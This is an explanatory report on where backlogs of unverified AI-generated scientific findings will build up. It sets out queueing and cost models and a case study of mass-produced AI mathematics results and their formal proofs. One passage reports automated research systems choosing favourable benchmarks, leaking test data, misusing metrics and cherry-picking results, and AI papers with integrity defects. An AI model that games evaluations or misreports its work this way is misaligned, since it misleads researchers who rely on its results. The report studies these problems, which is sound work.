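# Which scientific fields will first build up unverified AI-generated findings?

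## What is a backlog of unverified findings, and what counts as checking one?

A backlog of unverified findings is a stock of scientific claims that deserve a proper test that nobody has started yet. Scientists have always had some backlog, since thinking of an idea usually takes less work than testing it. Artificial intelligence has widened that gap. AI systems built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now search the literature, write code, run computer experiments and draft the paper, while more specialised systems propose thousands of proteins, crystals and drugs. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, The AI Scientist, that wrote complete research papers for about $15 each, and another, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or about one every 2.3 hours.

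Somebody then has to find out which results are true. That may take a computer a few seconds or a hospital several years, so the backlog should grow at very different speeds in mathematics, software, materials science, biology, medicine and social science. To predict where it will build up first, we have to decide carefully what to count, because researchers and journalists use words like "discovery" and "verified" to mean different things.

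### Findings, candidates and screening

A finding is a specific claim that someone offers as true, such as that a theorem holds, that a program contains a certain flaw, that a compound is stable, that a drug lowers blood pressure, or that a tax cut raises employment. A candidate is a machine-generated prediction or design that its makers do not yet claim is established. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted 200 million protein structures. Each of them is a candidate until someone has examined the real protein.

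Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that in drug research and materials science, "discovery" often means identifying a promising compound before anyone has shown that it works. A headline about thousands of newly discovered materials may therefore be about candidates rather than findings. If every candidate counted as an unverified finding, the field that generated the most candidates would rank first, even if nobody ever had reason to test more than a small fraction of them.

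The important number is how many claims merit a decisive check, the test whose result specialists in a field accept as settling a finding for practical purposes. Claims usually go through screening first, a quick and fallible test that determines which ones go on to the decisive check. A chemist might use a simulation to rule out most of a list of compounds before booking any laboratory time. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the trade-off. Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so discarding one by mistake may lose an important discovery, but every wrong one that passes screening takes up an expert's time. A laboratory can quickly shorten its queue by screening more strictly, but it will unknowingly discard some true results.

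### What belongs in the backlog

The backlog is the set of findings that merit a decisive check that has not yet started. A candidate joins the backlog when it survives screening, because someone then has a reason to pay for the check.

The backlog doesn't include findings that are already being checked. If a drug waits two years for a hospital with room to run its clinical trial, and the trial then takes three years, the drug is in the backlog only for the first two years. The two delays also have different remedies, since more trial sites would shorten the wait but not the trial.

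Few sciences keep records that show the difference, but software security does to some extent. The US standards institute NIST (2022) runs a public database of software flaws and labels each entry to show whether analysis is pending, under way or not scheduled. The analysts add details such as severity but do not set out to confirm that the flaw exists, so their work is not a decisive check, though this is the right kind of record-keeping. In April 2026 the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said that "our backlog keeps increasing", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST also dropped routine analysis of unprocessed entries from before March 1, a change that can shrink the queue without anyone examining the entries in it.

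For science as a whole, the evidence is only rough. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Many untested hypotheses are ones nobody would pay to test, so the survey is better evidence that the backlog is growing than of how large it is.

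Old human papers that nobody ever replicated are a separate problem. Mo recalls that in 2015 a large collaboration could replicate only 36% of the psychology studies it examined, and that more than 70% of 1,500 scientists surveyed had failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. Nobody plans to test most unreplicated papers, and including them would raise psychology and biomedicine in any ranking for reasons that predate AI. They still matter to the forecast because the people who would have to check AI-generated work in those fields never caught up with the human work. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for claims that pile up when new work arrives faster than the research community can process it. The term is similar to "backlog" but broader, since it covers unresolved claims in general.

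### From peer review to success in use

Peer review, in which a journal or conference asks a few specialists to comment on a manuscript, is the weakest form of what people call checking. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973, as Mo notes. Reviewers judge whether the work is new, important and right. Ma (2026) argues in *Toward an Engineering of Science* that much of the work lies in deciding whether it is right. A reviewer can often guess at novelty and importance from the abstract, but judging validity requires them to identify the claims, find the evidence for each, work out the author's unstated assumptions and see whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

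Even a careful reviewer usually has only the paper, and in most sciences the evidence is elsewhere, such as in a freezer or a patient's records. Mo describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two automated research systems and found that they chose favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and picked the best results afterwards. Someone reading the finished paper could easily miss all of this; the evaluators needed the logs and the code. More recently, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). None of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. Both studies cover AI-generated papers, so they show little about how well referees handle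 work in which people use AI for one part of the job.

Mathematics is a partial exception. A written proof contains its own evidence, so a specialist who reads it line by line tests the claim itself. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. An outside group that included Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified the proof (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026), which is more than ordinary referees usually do.

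Reproduction, which means rerunning the original analysis on the original data, is a stronger check. It catches coding errors and invented results, but if the data are bad, the rerun will give the same wrong answer. Outsiders often can't rerun the analysis at all. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. The sample is small, and the survey treats such rates as rough indications.

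A formal or laboratory test checks the claim itself. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and chemists can make a compound and measure it. These tests are not equally reliable. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI discovery, uses *r* for the probability that a check accepts a true result and δ for the rate at which it accepts false ones. For a formal proof, *r* = 1 and δ = 0. When researchers test a molecule at the bench or in a simulation, *r* may be below 1 and δ above 0, so some good molecules may fail and some bad ones may pass.

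Replication tests the same claim with new data, preferably collected by people with no stake in the answer. It guards against chance results and the quirks of a single laboratory. Agreement among several AI models is no substitute, because models that share training data can also share failures, as DeBardeleben (2026) explains in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) also states that agreement among models is not independent verification.

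The most convincing check is success in use, when other people build on a finding for years, in conditions its authors never thought of, and it keeps working, but this is very slow. The mathematician Terence Tao, interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel in *Terence Tao*, called this the test of time and gave the example of Copernicus's sun-centred model, which predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler's later work. An astronomer who judged the two models by their early accuracy would have rejected the better one.

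Ding and colleagues rank checks differently, on a scale with eight levels. Proof checkers come first, followed by executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators, with expert judgement sixth and the AI model's own opinion last. They rank a check by whether passing it means that the claim is true, and by how hard it is for an AI system to pass without being right. A quick automatic test ranks above a slow and careful human reader because fluent writing can sway the reader. This scale is probably the better guide for machine-generated work, and peer review ranks low on both scales.

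### The decisive check in six fields

Specialists in different fields stop at different points on the way up.

| Field | Decisive check |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | A proof of the correctly stated theorem that Lean or a similar checker accepts, or that specialists have read in full without finding a gap |
| Software | A demonstration that triggers the flaw in the actual program |
| Materials science | Synthesis of the compound, then measurement of its structure and of the property in question |
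| Biology | A laboratory experiment on the predicted molecule or mechanism |
| Medicine | A randomised controlled trial in patients |
| Social science | A replication with new data |

A finding settled "for practical purposes" can still be wrong. According to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. That is true of the proof, but as Ding and colleagues point out, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind, because the proof checker cannot. In medicine, Cornelio and colleagues call the randomised trial the gold standard, but add that practical limits often force researchers to rely on observational studies and pooled analyses of existing data.

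### "Discovery scales faster than verification"

The idea of a backlog of unverified findings depends on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938 between the context of discovery, or how scientists arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, or how they show that it holds. Kekulé said he found the structure of benzene in a dream, which didn't matter because chemists could test the structure by other means.

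Some researchers have recently claimed that AI has sped up generating findings far more than checking them. Cornelio and colleagues circulated their article in September 2025, and the December revision includes a diagram in which many AI-generated hypotheses run into a narrow passage labeled "verification bottleneck". One of them, Cory-Wright, later made the same case for general readers in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*. The abstract of *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, states that "discovery scales faster than verification" because current AI is much better at generating plausible claims than at verifying them. The paper acknowledges that others had already raised this concern and adds proposals for coping with it, such as using prediction markets to help choose which claims to verify first and giving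 each claim a provisional status that reflects how deeply anyone has checked it.

In their August 2026 survey of AI scientists, Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" to mean that automated systems can finish a research task, but outsiders often lack what they would need to verify the result. Mo uses the same term and tries to estimate how fast the gap could grow. The evaluation group METR had found that the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. From this, Mo calculates that the gap could widen by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years if human checking capacity stays constant. That figure deserves little weight, because task length doesn't measure the number of findings and checking capacity will not stay constant if AI can do part of the checking.

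Ma's explanation of the imbalance is more useful. Writing a plausible paper used to take months of skilled work, which kept many bad papers from being written. AI has removed much of that work but hasn't reduced the work of checking by as much. Better tools for writing papers also let one person produce many more of them, while someone still has to apply better tools for checking to each paper in turn.

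### Why the fields should differ

DeBardeleben raises and largely accepts the objection that if AI makes reasoning easier, it should also make checking easier, at least where checking consists of reasoning. But a model cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. The six fields therefore divide roughly by the resources their checks use.

Checking a formal proof or running a software test takes computing time. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that researchers in mathematics and program search can verify a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it exists, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Materials science and biology require physical specimens. Someone has to prepare the specimen, perhaps get through a safety review, and find time on an instrument, and beam time at an accelerator stays limited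 however cheap computing becomes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) stresses that the measurement then needs interpreting. In medicine, doctors must recruit patients and then follow them. Some claims take years to check, such as whether a new school reform raises earnings at the age of thirty.

Automation may change these boundaries. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that disciplines may speed up at different rates, depending on how well they remove their validation bottlenecks, for instance by offering physical experiments as programmable services. DeBardeleben thinks automated laboratories are most useful where specimens and protocols are standard, and less useful for field campaigns or unique observations. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports from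 the Google and MIT study that researchers so far use AI a great deal but get less out of it in the laboratory.

Fields where findings are easy to check attract more AI output, so they may build up a backlog before fields where checking is slow. DeBardeleben expects the change to come first in mathematics and software, because in those fields the whole loop from idea to test can run inside a computer. If claims arrive by the thousand, specialists can fall behind within weeks even when each check takes only an afternoon. A ten-year trial causes no backlog in a field with enough hospitals and few drugs to test.

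## How can output and checking cost be turned into a forecast?

A backlog starts when findings that merit a decisive check appear faster than the field can complete those checks. To forecast a backlog, we need to estimate both rates and how fast each is growing.

Checking capacity is the number of decisive checks a field can complete in a year. The simplest way to estimate it is to divide the money by the price:

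*capacity = yearly checking budget ÷ cost per check*

A field that spends $10 million a year on checks costing $10,000 each can complete 1,000 a year if it has enough trained staff and equipment. If its staff can complete only 600, its capacity is 600, and a bigger budget won't increase that until the field has hired and trained more people.

The cost per check can rise or fall. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* gives an example of each. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for about 7% fewer drugs each year.

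The price also has to be for a test that settles the question. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) divides the cost of a test by its decisiveness, a number between 0 and 1. A $1,000 simulation with a decisiveness of 0.1 therefore has an effective cost of $10,000, the same as a $10,000 experiment that leaves no doubt. Nobody has a good way to measure decisiveness, but the adjustment keeps a field from appearing to check findings quickly just because it runs many cheap tests that settle little.

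The backlog then follows from simple bookkeeping, as long as it never drops below zero:

*backlog at the end of the year = backlog at the start + output − capacity*

*wait ≈ backlog ÷ capacity*

If 500 findings are waiting and the field can check 1,000 a year, a new finding at the back of the queue waits about six months.

### When output overtakes capacity

Suppose output is *R* findings a year and grows at rate *a*, while capacity is *K* checks a year and grows at rate *b*. After *t* years, output is *R*e^(*at*) and capacity is *K*e^(*bt*). Setting the two equal gives the crossing time, when the backlog starts:

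*t* = ln(*K*/*R*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *a* and *b* are continuous annual growth rates. A quantity that doubles every six months has a rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.39, and one that grows 10% a year has a rate of ln 1.1, or about 0.095. If capacity starts out larger than output and grows at least as fast, output never exceeds it. If output is already larger than capacity, the backlog has started.

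In this invented example, a field produces 200 findings a year, and its output doubles every six months. It can check 1,000 findings a year, and that capacity grows 10% annually. Output would overtake checking capacity after ln 5 ÷ (1.39 − 0.095) years, or about 1.25 years.

| Years from now | Output per year | Capacity per year | Backlog | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000 | 0 | none |
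| 1 | 800 | 1,100 | 0 | none |
| 1.25 | 1,130 | 1,130 | 0 | none |
| 2.25 | 4,500 | 1,240 | 1,250 | about 1 year |
| 3.25 | 18,000 | 1,360 | 9,700 | about 7 years |

Each backlog figure is the total difference between the two curves after they cross. If both rates equal *X* at the crossing, the backlog *s* years later is *X* × [(e^(*as*) − 1)/*a* − (e^(*bs*) − 1)/*b*]. The seven-year wait in the last row is a little too long because dividing the backlog by today's capacity ignores future growth. If capacity kept growing at 10%, the last finding in the queue would wait about five and a half years.

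In its first year, this field checks every finding promptly and has capacity to spare. Two years after output overtakes checking capacity, the expected wait for a new finding is longer than most research grants last. Someone who looked only at current waiting times would have had no warning of this delay.

Because the formula takes a logarithm, the starting levels have a fairly small effect on the forecast. Doubling the invented field's capacity would delay the backlog by only about six months. With the original capacity but output doubling every twelve months, the backlog would begin after 2.7 years rather than 1.25. Rough estimates of output and capacity, which in real fields are often known only to within a factor of two or three, can therefore still be useful, but the growth rates need to be accurate. The formula is most useful over a few years because exponential growth doesn't continue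 indefinitely.

You et al. call the same ratio of output to capacity, adjusted for decisiveness, "verification pressure". They assume that when it is above one, the share of claims that get checked is one divided by the ratio. A year after the crossing, the invented field's output is about 3.6 times its capacity, so a little over a quarter of new findings would be checked. The rest would never be checked, whereas in the queue they stay in line. Both probably happen in real fields, since people give up on findings that have waited long enough.

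### Long checks without a backlog

A field can have hundreds of unconfirmed findings and no backlog. Another invented field produces 50 findings a year, each of which needs a six-year trial. If the field can run 300 trials at once, every trial can start immediately.

Under Little's law, a result in queueing theory that John Little proved in 1961, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. The second field produces fifty findings a year and takes six years to check each one, so 300 findings are unconfirmed at any given time even though none are waiting for a check to start. In the first field, a year after the crossing, 1,250 findings are waiting, and if each check takes a day, only three or four checks are under way. More laboratories would therefore help the first field a great deal, but they wouldn't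 help the second, where every unconfirmed finding is already being checked.

Slow checks don't make a backlog grow quickly either. If the second field's output rose to 60 findings a year and stayed there, its backlog would grow by ten a year and reach 50 after five years. A new finding would then wait about a year, which is short compared with the trial.

The bookkeeping above does leave out one kind of delay. Findings arrive irregularly, so some of them queue even when the field has enough capacity on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to a team that handles one task at a time:

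*average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task*

In this formula, ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, and *c* is the standard deviation of task length divided by the average length. If *c* is 1 and the team is busy half the time, the average wait equals the average length of one task. It rises to nine task lengths at 90% and ninety-nine at 99%.

A team that completes 1,000 checks a year can clear nine checks in about three days, which hardly matters to a forecast made in years. A single instrument that needs a month per check would have a nine-month wait at 90% use, even though its capacity still exceeds demand. Waits should be shorter in fields with many interchangeable laboratories, because the next finding can go to whichever laboratory is free. The crossing time is therefore a reasonable guide for those fields, but in fields that depend on one or two special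 facilities, long waits begin before it.

### How screening changes the output rate

The output rate depends on how strictly a field screens its candidates. If *N* candidates go through a screen and a share *p* of them are true, the number that go on to the decisive check is

*N* × [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × δ]

where *r* is now the probability that the screen passes a true candidate and δ the probability that it passes a false one. Suppose an AI system produces 100,000 candidates, of which 1% are true, and the screen passes 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. Then 5,850 candidates go on to the decisive check, but only 900 of them are true. Halving the rate of false passes would reduce the queue to 3,375 without losing a single true result, which is a much cheaper way to shorten it than building more laboratories.

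In practice, δ may be higher than the makers of a screen believe. Yuheng Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, points out that protein designers often use the same structure predictor to generate designs and to score them, so the designs can become tuned to whatever the predictor scores highly. In one study Ding cites, a substantial proportion of the candidates that AlphaFold3 scored highly were false positives.

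*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) treats the choice of how strictly to screen candidates as a search problem. An innovator ranks candidates by predicted probability of success, tests them from the top down, and stops at the first success or when the expected payoff of another test falls below its cost. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $10,000, it makes sense to test any candidate with at least a 1% chance of success.

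Under this rule, cheaper tests could make the backlog longer, which the capacity formula alone would not show. If the cost of a test falls to $1,000, the same budget pays for ten times as many tests, but candidates with only a 0.1% chance now merit one too. The backlog could grow if more than ten times as many candidates are above the new threshold as were above the old one. This seems quite possible for AI-generated candidates, since those with a low chance are usually much more common than those with a high one.

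Better predictions can also raise or lower the demand for testing. If each candidate has a 1% chance of success, an innovator needs 100 tests on average to find one that works, but only 10 if AI raises the chance to 10%. Better odds also make it worth paying for projects that nobody would have started before. A related paper, *Superhuman science*, finds that whether demand rises or falls depends on the type of innovation.

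The savings also depend on testing candidates one at a time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that innovators tend to do this when tests are fast and to test in parallel when tests are slow. When each test takes years, testing many candidates at once avoids long delays but gives up the chance to stop early. Fields with slow checks may therefore use more of their checking capacity for each success.

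DeBardeleben observes that ideas are selected twice, first when someone decides which ones get computer time and again when a facility decides which proposals to admit. The output rate should include only proposals that the facility would have good reason to admit.

### Counting findings or weighting them

So far every finding has counted equally, but finding a cure for a common cancer matters more than determining the stability of a compound nobody intends to use. One alternative is to weight each finding by its importance and add up the weights.

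The number of unchecked findings and the weighted backlog can change by very different amounts. Suppose that 50 of the 1,250 findings in the invented backlog each have a weight of 100 and the other 1,200 each have a weight of 1. If checkers start with the 50 most important findings, they finish those in about two weeks. The count falls by 4%, while the weighted backlog falls by 81%. A field that is good at choosing what to check first could therefore have a huge backlog that does little harm.

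People often can't tell how important a finding is until they have checked it, and a field's specialists will usually rate their own findings highly. Simple counts of findings are easier to compare between fields than counts weighted by importance, so they are a better basis for predicting where a backlog will appear first. Weighting is better for judging how much the backlog matters, because the field with the highest count may not be the one that most needs help.

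### Published models and forecasts

The largest published forecast is still Mo's, of 250- to 30,000-fold growth in five years. It comes from counting doublings of AI task length. Over five years, task length would double 15 times at METR's faster pace and a little over eight times at the slower one, which gives a range of 2⁸ to 2¹⁵. In the notation above, Mo uses the growth of task length for *a* and sets *b* to zero.

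Even if output did grow that fast, we couldn't use the projection to predict when a backlog would start, because it doesn't include the starting levels of output and checking capacity. A field that can check 1,000 times its current output could absorb a 250-fold increase without a backlog.

The length of tasks that AI can do has also grown much faster so far than the number of papers submitted to journals. Peter Achim, an economist at the University of York, collected submission figures in an October 2026 paper also called *The Verification Bottleneck*. Submissions to Elsevier's journals rose about 20% between 2024 and 2025, and those to Springer Nature's rose more than 30%. Five years at those rates would multiply submissions by between 2.5 and 3.7. However, papers are a poor measure of findings, and growth may well speed up as AI agents improve.

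Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the economy as a whole and try to explain which tasks people will be able to verify. They compare a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, with a cost to verify:

*cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time ÷ expert's experience*

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the true outcome, from milliseconds for an error in a computer program to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often see where something is heading before the final result arrives. But more experienced experts also earn more. If one expert works twice as fast as another and charges three times as much an hour, each check costs 50% more.

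In this model, a task is unverifiable when verifying it costs more than anyone would pay. Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can affordably verify, and they expect it to widen. They don't estimate the gap for any science, so the model describes how unverified work could build up but doesn't forecast which fields will see it first.

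Their formula also counts slow feedback as a cost in itself, because someone remains responsible for an error until it is discovered. That is reasonable for estimating the risk of acting on an unverified result. It would be misleading in a backlog forecast, because a six-year trial that starts today gives slow feedback but isn't waiting in a queue.

In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. They multiply the productivity of the stages together, so one slow stage reduces the output of the whole process. A team that became ten times better at designing molecules but ten times worse at testing them would gain nothing. *AI in Science* also reports a forecast by Jones and Tonetti for the whole economy, in which automation gradually speeds up growth but the slowest-improving tasks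 limit the total. Output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40.

Once a field produces findings faster than it can check them, producing more does not increase the number it confirms each year, unless better screening raises the share of true findings among those it checks.

### Does checking capacity stay constant?

The invented field shows when the assumption of constant capacity matters. With constant capacity, the crossing would come after 1.16 years, only slightly sooner than the 1.25 years with 10% growth. If capacity doubled every year, the crossing would come after 2.3 years, and if it doubled every six months, there would be no crossing. Assuming constant capacity therefore makes little difference where capacity grows slowly, but it causes a serious error where capacity can grow as fast as output. Mo's projection is very sensitive to this assumption.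 If capacity doubled every year, the projected range would shrink from 250–30,000 to about 8–1,000.

The assumption fits the evidence fairly well for work that depends on people reading. Achim cites data from one large manuscript-submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled while the share reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, so the number of accepted reviews must have stayed roughly flat or risen slightly. Peer review is the weakest kind of check, but the specialists who do it are often the ones a field would need for stronger checks.

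Reviewing capacity could even fall. In Achim's model, reviewers give their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science, and editors use a paper's scope as a rough sign of its quality. When AI makes ambitious-looking papers easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, reviewers spend more of their time on poor work, and some of them stop reviewing. If editors could see quality directly, the same advances in AI would not reduce reviewing and might increase it. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests that capacity is most at risk in fields where editors can learn little about a paper's quality from a quick look.

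Catalini and colleagues describe a slower decline. Experts learn to spot errors by doing routine work when they are young, so if AI takes over that work, fewer people will become experts. This would take at least several years to reduce a field's capacity to check findings, so it affects how long a backlog lasts more than which field develops one first.

However, computers can check many results as fast as other computers produce them. DeBardeleben gives the example of the degree–diameter problem, the problem of finding the largest possible network when each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a limited number of steps. A public table tracks the record for 126 versions of the problem, and people replaced records 192 times in 2026 up to October 7. Checking a proposed network takes only computation. DeBardeleben cautions that older records are incomplete and that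 the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase, but a field like this clearly doesn't have constant checking capacity. Autoformalization could also let computers check proofs that people write in ordinary language.

Laboratory capacity can also grow, often in jumps. Yuheng Ding cites one project that produced about 776,000 measurements of how stably proteins fold, and another that assembled chemical measurements for about two million RNA sequences. Such methods make one kind of measurement extremely cheap, so they help only with findings that the measurement would settle. Measuring how stably a protein folds, for example, doesn't show whether it would work as a drug.

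Money can also add capacity. Agrawal and colleagues argue that better AI predictions raise the return on testing, which should encourage investment in laboratories, though they think this investment may not happen without government help. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories. The essay also warns that such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields, and can't make cells grow faster.

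A field can also seem to keep up by checking less carefully. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers write *k* times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, each manuscript gets about 1/*k* of the attention. Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less carefully can be rational, since every hour spent on one draft delays all the others. In their analysis, reviewers let more AI output through unchecked as the queue grows, and some of the errors come back later as extra work. An increase in completed checks is therefore good evidence of rising capacity only if the standard of checking hasn't dropped.

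### The field estimate

A field estimate collects the inputs to the equations for one field: its output rate, cost per check, checking time, checking capacity, and the yearly growth of its output and capacity. The first hypothetical field produces 200 findings a year and can check 1,000. Each check costs $10,000 and takes one day. Output doubles every six months, while checking capacity grows 10% a year.

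Capacity is usually the hardest figure to find. It can be estimated as the lower of two numbers: the budget divided by the cost per check, and the number of checks the field can run at once divided by the time each check takes. The number of checks completed last year is a reliable guide only if there was a queue, because otherwise some laboratories may have been idle and real capacity could be much higher.

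Checking human findings also uses up capacity. If the invented field spent 900 of its 1,000 checks on human findings, only 100 would be left for the 200 AI findings, and a backlog would already have started. A well-equipped field can therefore fall behind sooner than a poorer one if its laboratories were full before the AI findings arrived.

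## Why did a queue form in mathematics, where checking is cheap?

Mathematics has a backlog of unverified AI results, though it looks like one of the last fields that should develop one. A computer can easily check a proof written in Lean, and AI systems can now do most of the writing. But on a single day in October 2026, OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems, more than half of them without a formal proof. Computers have been working through those proofs quickly, but people have been much slower to confirm that each formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind.

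### From one result to 372

When OpenAI's model disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, specialists had only one result to check. According to *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), the mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof posted their version on the day of the announcement. The result entered the literature within weeks.

On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results, on problems ranging from sphere packing to the mathematics behind quantum-resistant encryption. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the text the model generated to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices. Kallel and El Louadi take this to be the cost per problem. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each result.

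The October 6 release was far larger, with 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27% (about 100), according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chatbot service. *On mass-produced math* converts this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000.

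The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Kallel and El Louadi had criticised the August release for omitting the number of attempts. They argued that without a success rate, nobody outside the company could estimate how much checking a given amount of computing would require.

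For comparison, the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, some because people rediscovered old solutions. The October release covered more than three times as many problems in one day.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on November 23 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

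### How many results had formal proofs?

Published accounts of the October release disagree about how many of its papers have formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, puts the share at about a third, while Leech and colleagues put it at 42%. DeMillo and Lipton's *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) counts 162 papers.

Much of the confusion comes from dividing by different totals, because there were almost twice as many manuscripts as problems. A count of 162 is 22% of the manuscripts but 44% of the 372 problems. Leech and colleagues appear to be counting problems, and 42% of 372 is 156, close to 162. Therefore, a little over two-fifths of the problems probably had a complete Lean proof in the first few days. A third would be only 124 problems, so Quanta may have used an earlier or stricter count.

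That left more than 200 problems without a formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". On October 7 the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on. By October 10 OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level.

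These 17 manuscripts are only 2.4% of the total, but that is a minimum, because after four days hardly anyone had read the rest.

OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), an analysis from later in October of how AI-written proofs are built, covers 524 Lean projects from the company. That is more than the number of problems, so one problem can evidently have several projects. Some projects may also be incomplete, because the study had to discard theorems containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. If the earlier figure of about 160 also counted projects, the number more than tripled within the month.

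### Proof checking sped up

Autoformalization was still unreliable in the spring of 2026. That May, Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reported that the work was full of errors.

*LeanMarathon* (2026), a June paper, gives an idea of how much time and money a system of several AI agents needs to formalize mathematics. The system's largest run worked on two theorems connected with Erdős problems and used 71 hours of computing. Because some agents worked in parallel, the longest chain of steps took 41 hours. The whole run cost $624.

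In early September, Anthropic announced that its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. On November 9, it announced that the same job now took 30 hours, about a ninth of the time. Anthropic's checking capacity did not necessarily grow ninefold, because the second run repeated a task the company had already completed, and running more agents at once can also shorten a job.

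The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups (the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry). The original proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one person had understood all of it. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. The company also formalized the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Mathlib, Lean's shared library, told Quanta Magazine that Axiom had "done impressive things".

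Some human results have also left the queue. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument grew to more than 500 pages, which is a lot for a referee to check. A formal proof was finished by November 10, 2026.

Smaller groups can do this work too. On Prove2Me, people propose results from papers and textbooks, and volunteers' AI agents formalize them piece by piece. The site has listed 101 completed projects and 27 open ones.

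Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formalization at Imperial College London, had himself spent years on Fermat's Last Theorem. After Anthropic's announcement, he predicted that AI would start formalizing new research as people produced it. If so, results would arrive with Lean proofs attached, and the backlog of unchecked proofs would disappear.

### What is left for people

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains that a successful Lean check proves only that the encoded proposition follows from the definitions, imported results and axioms in the file.

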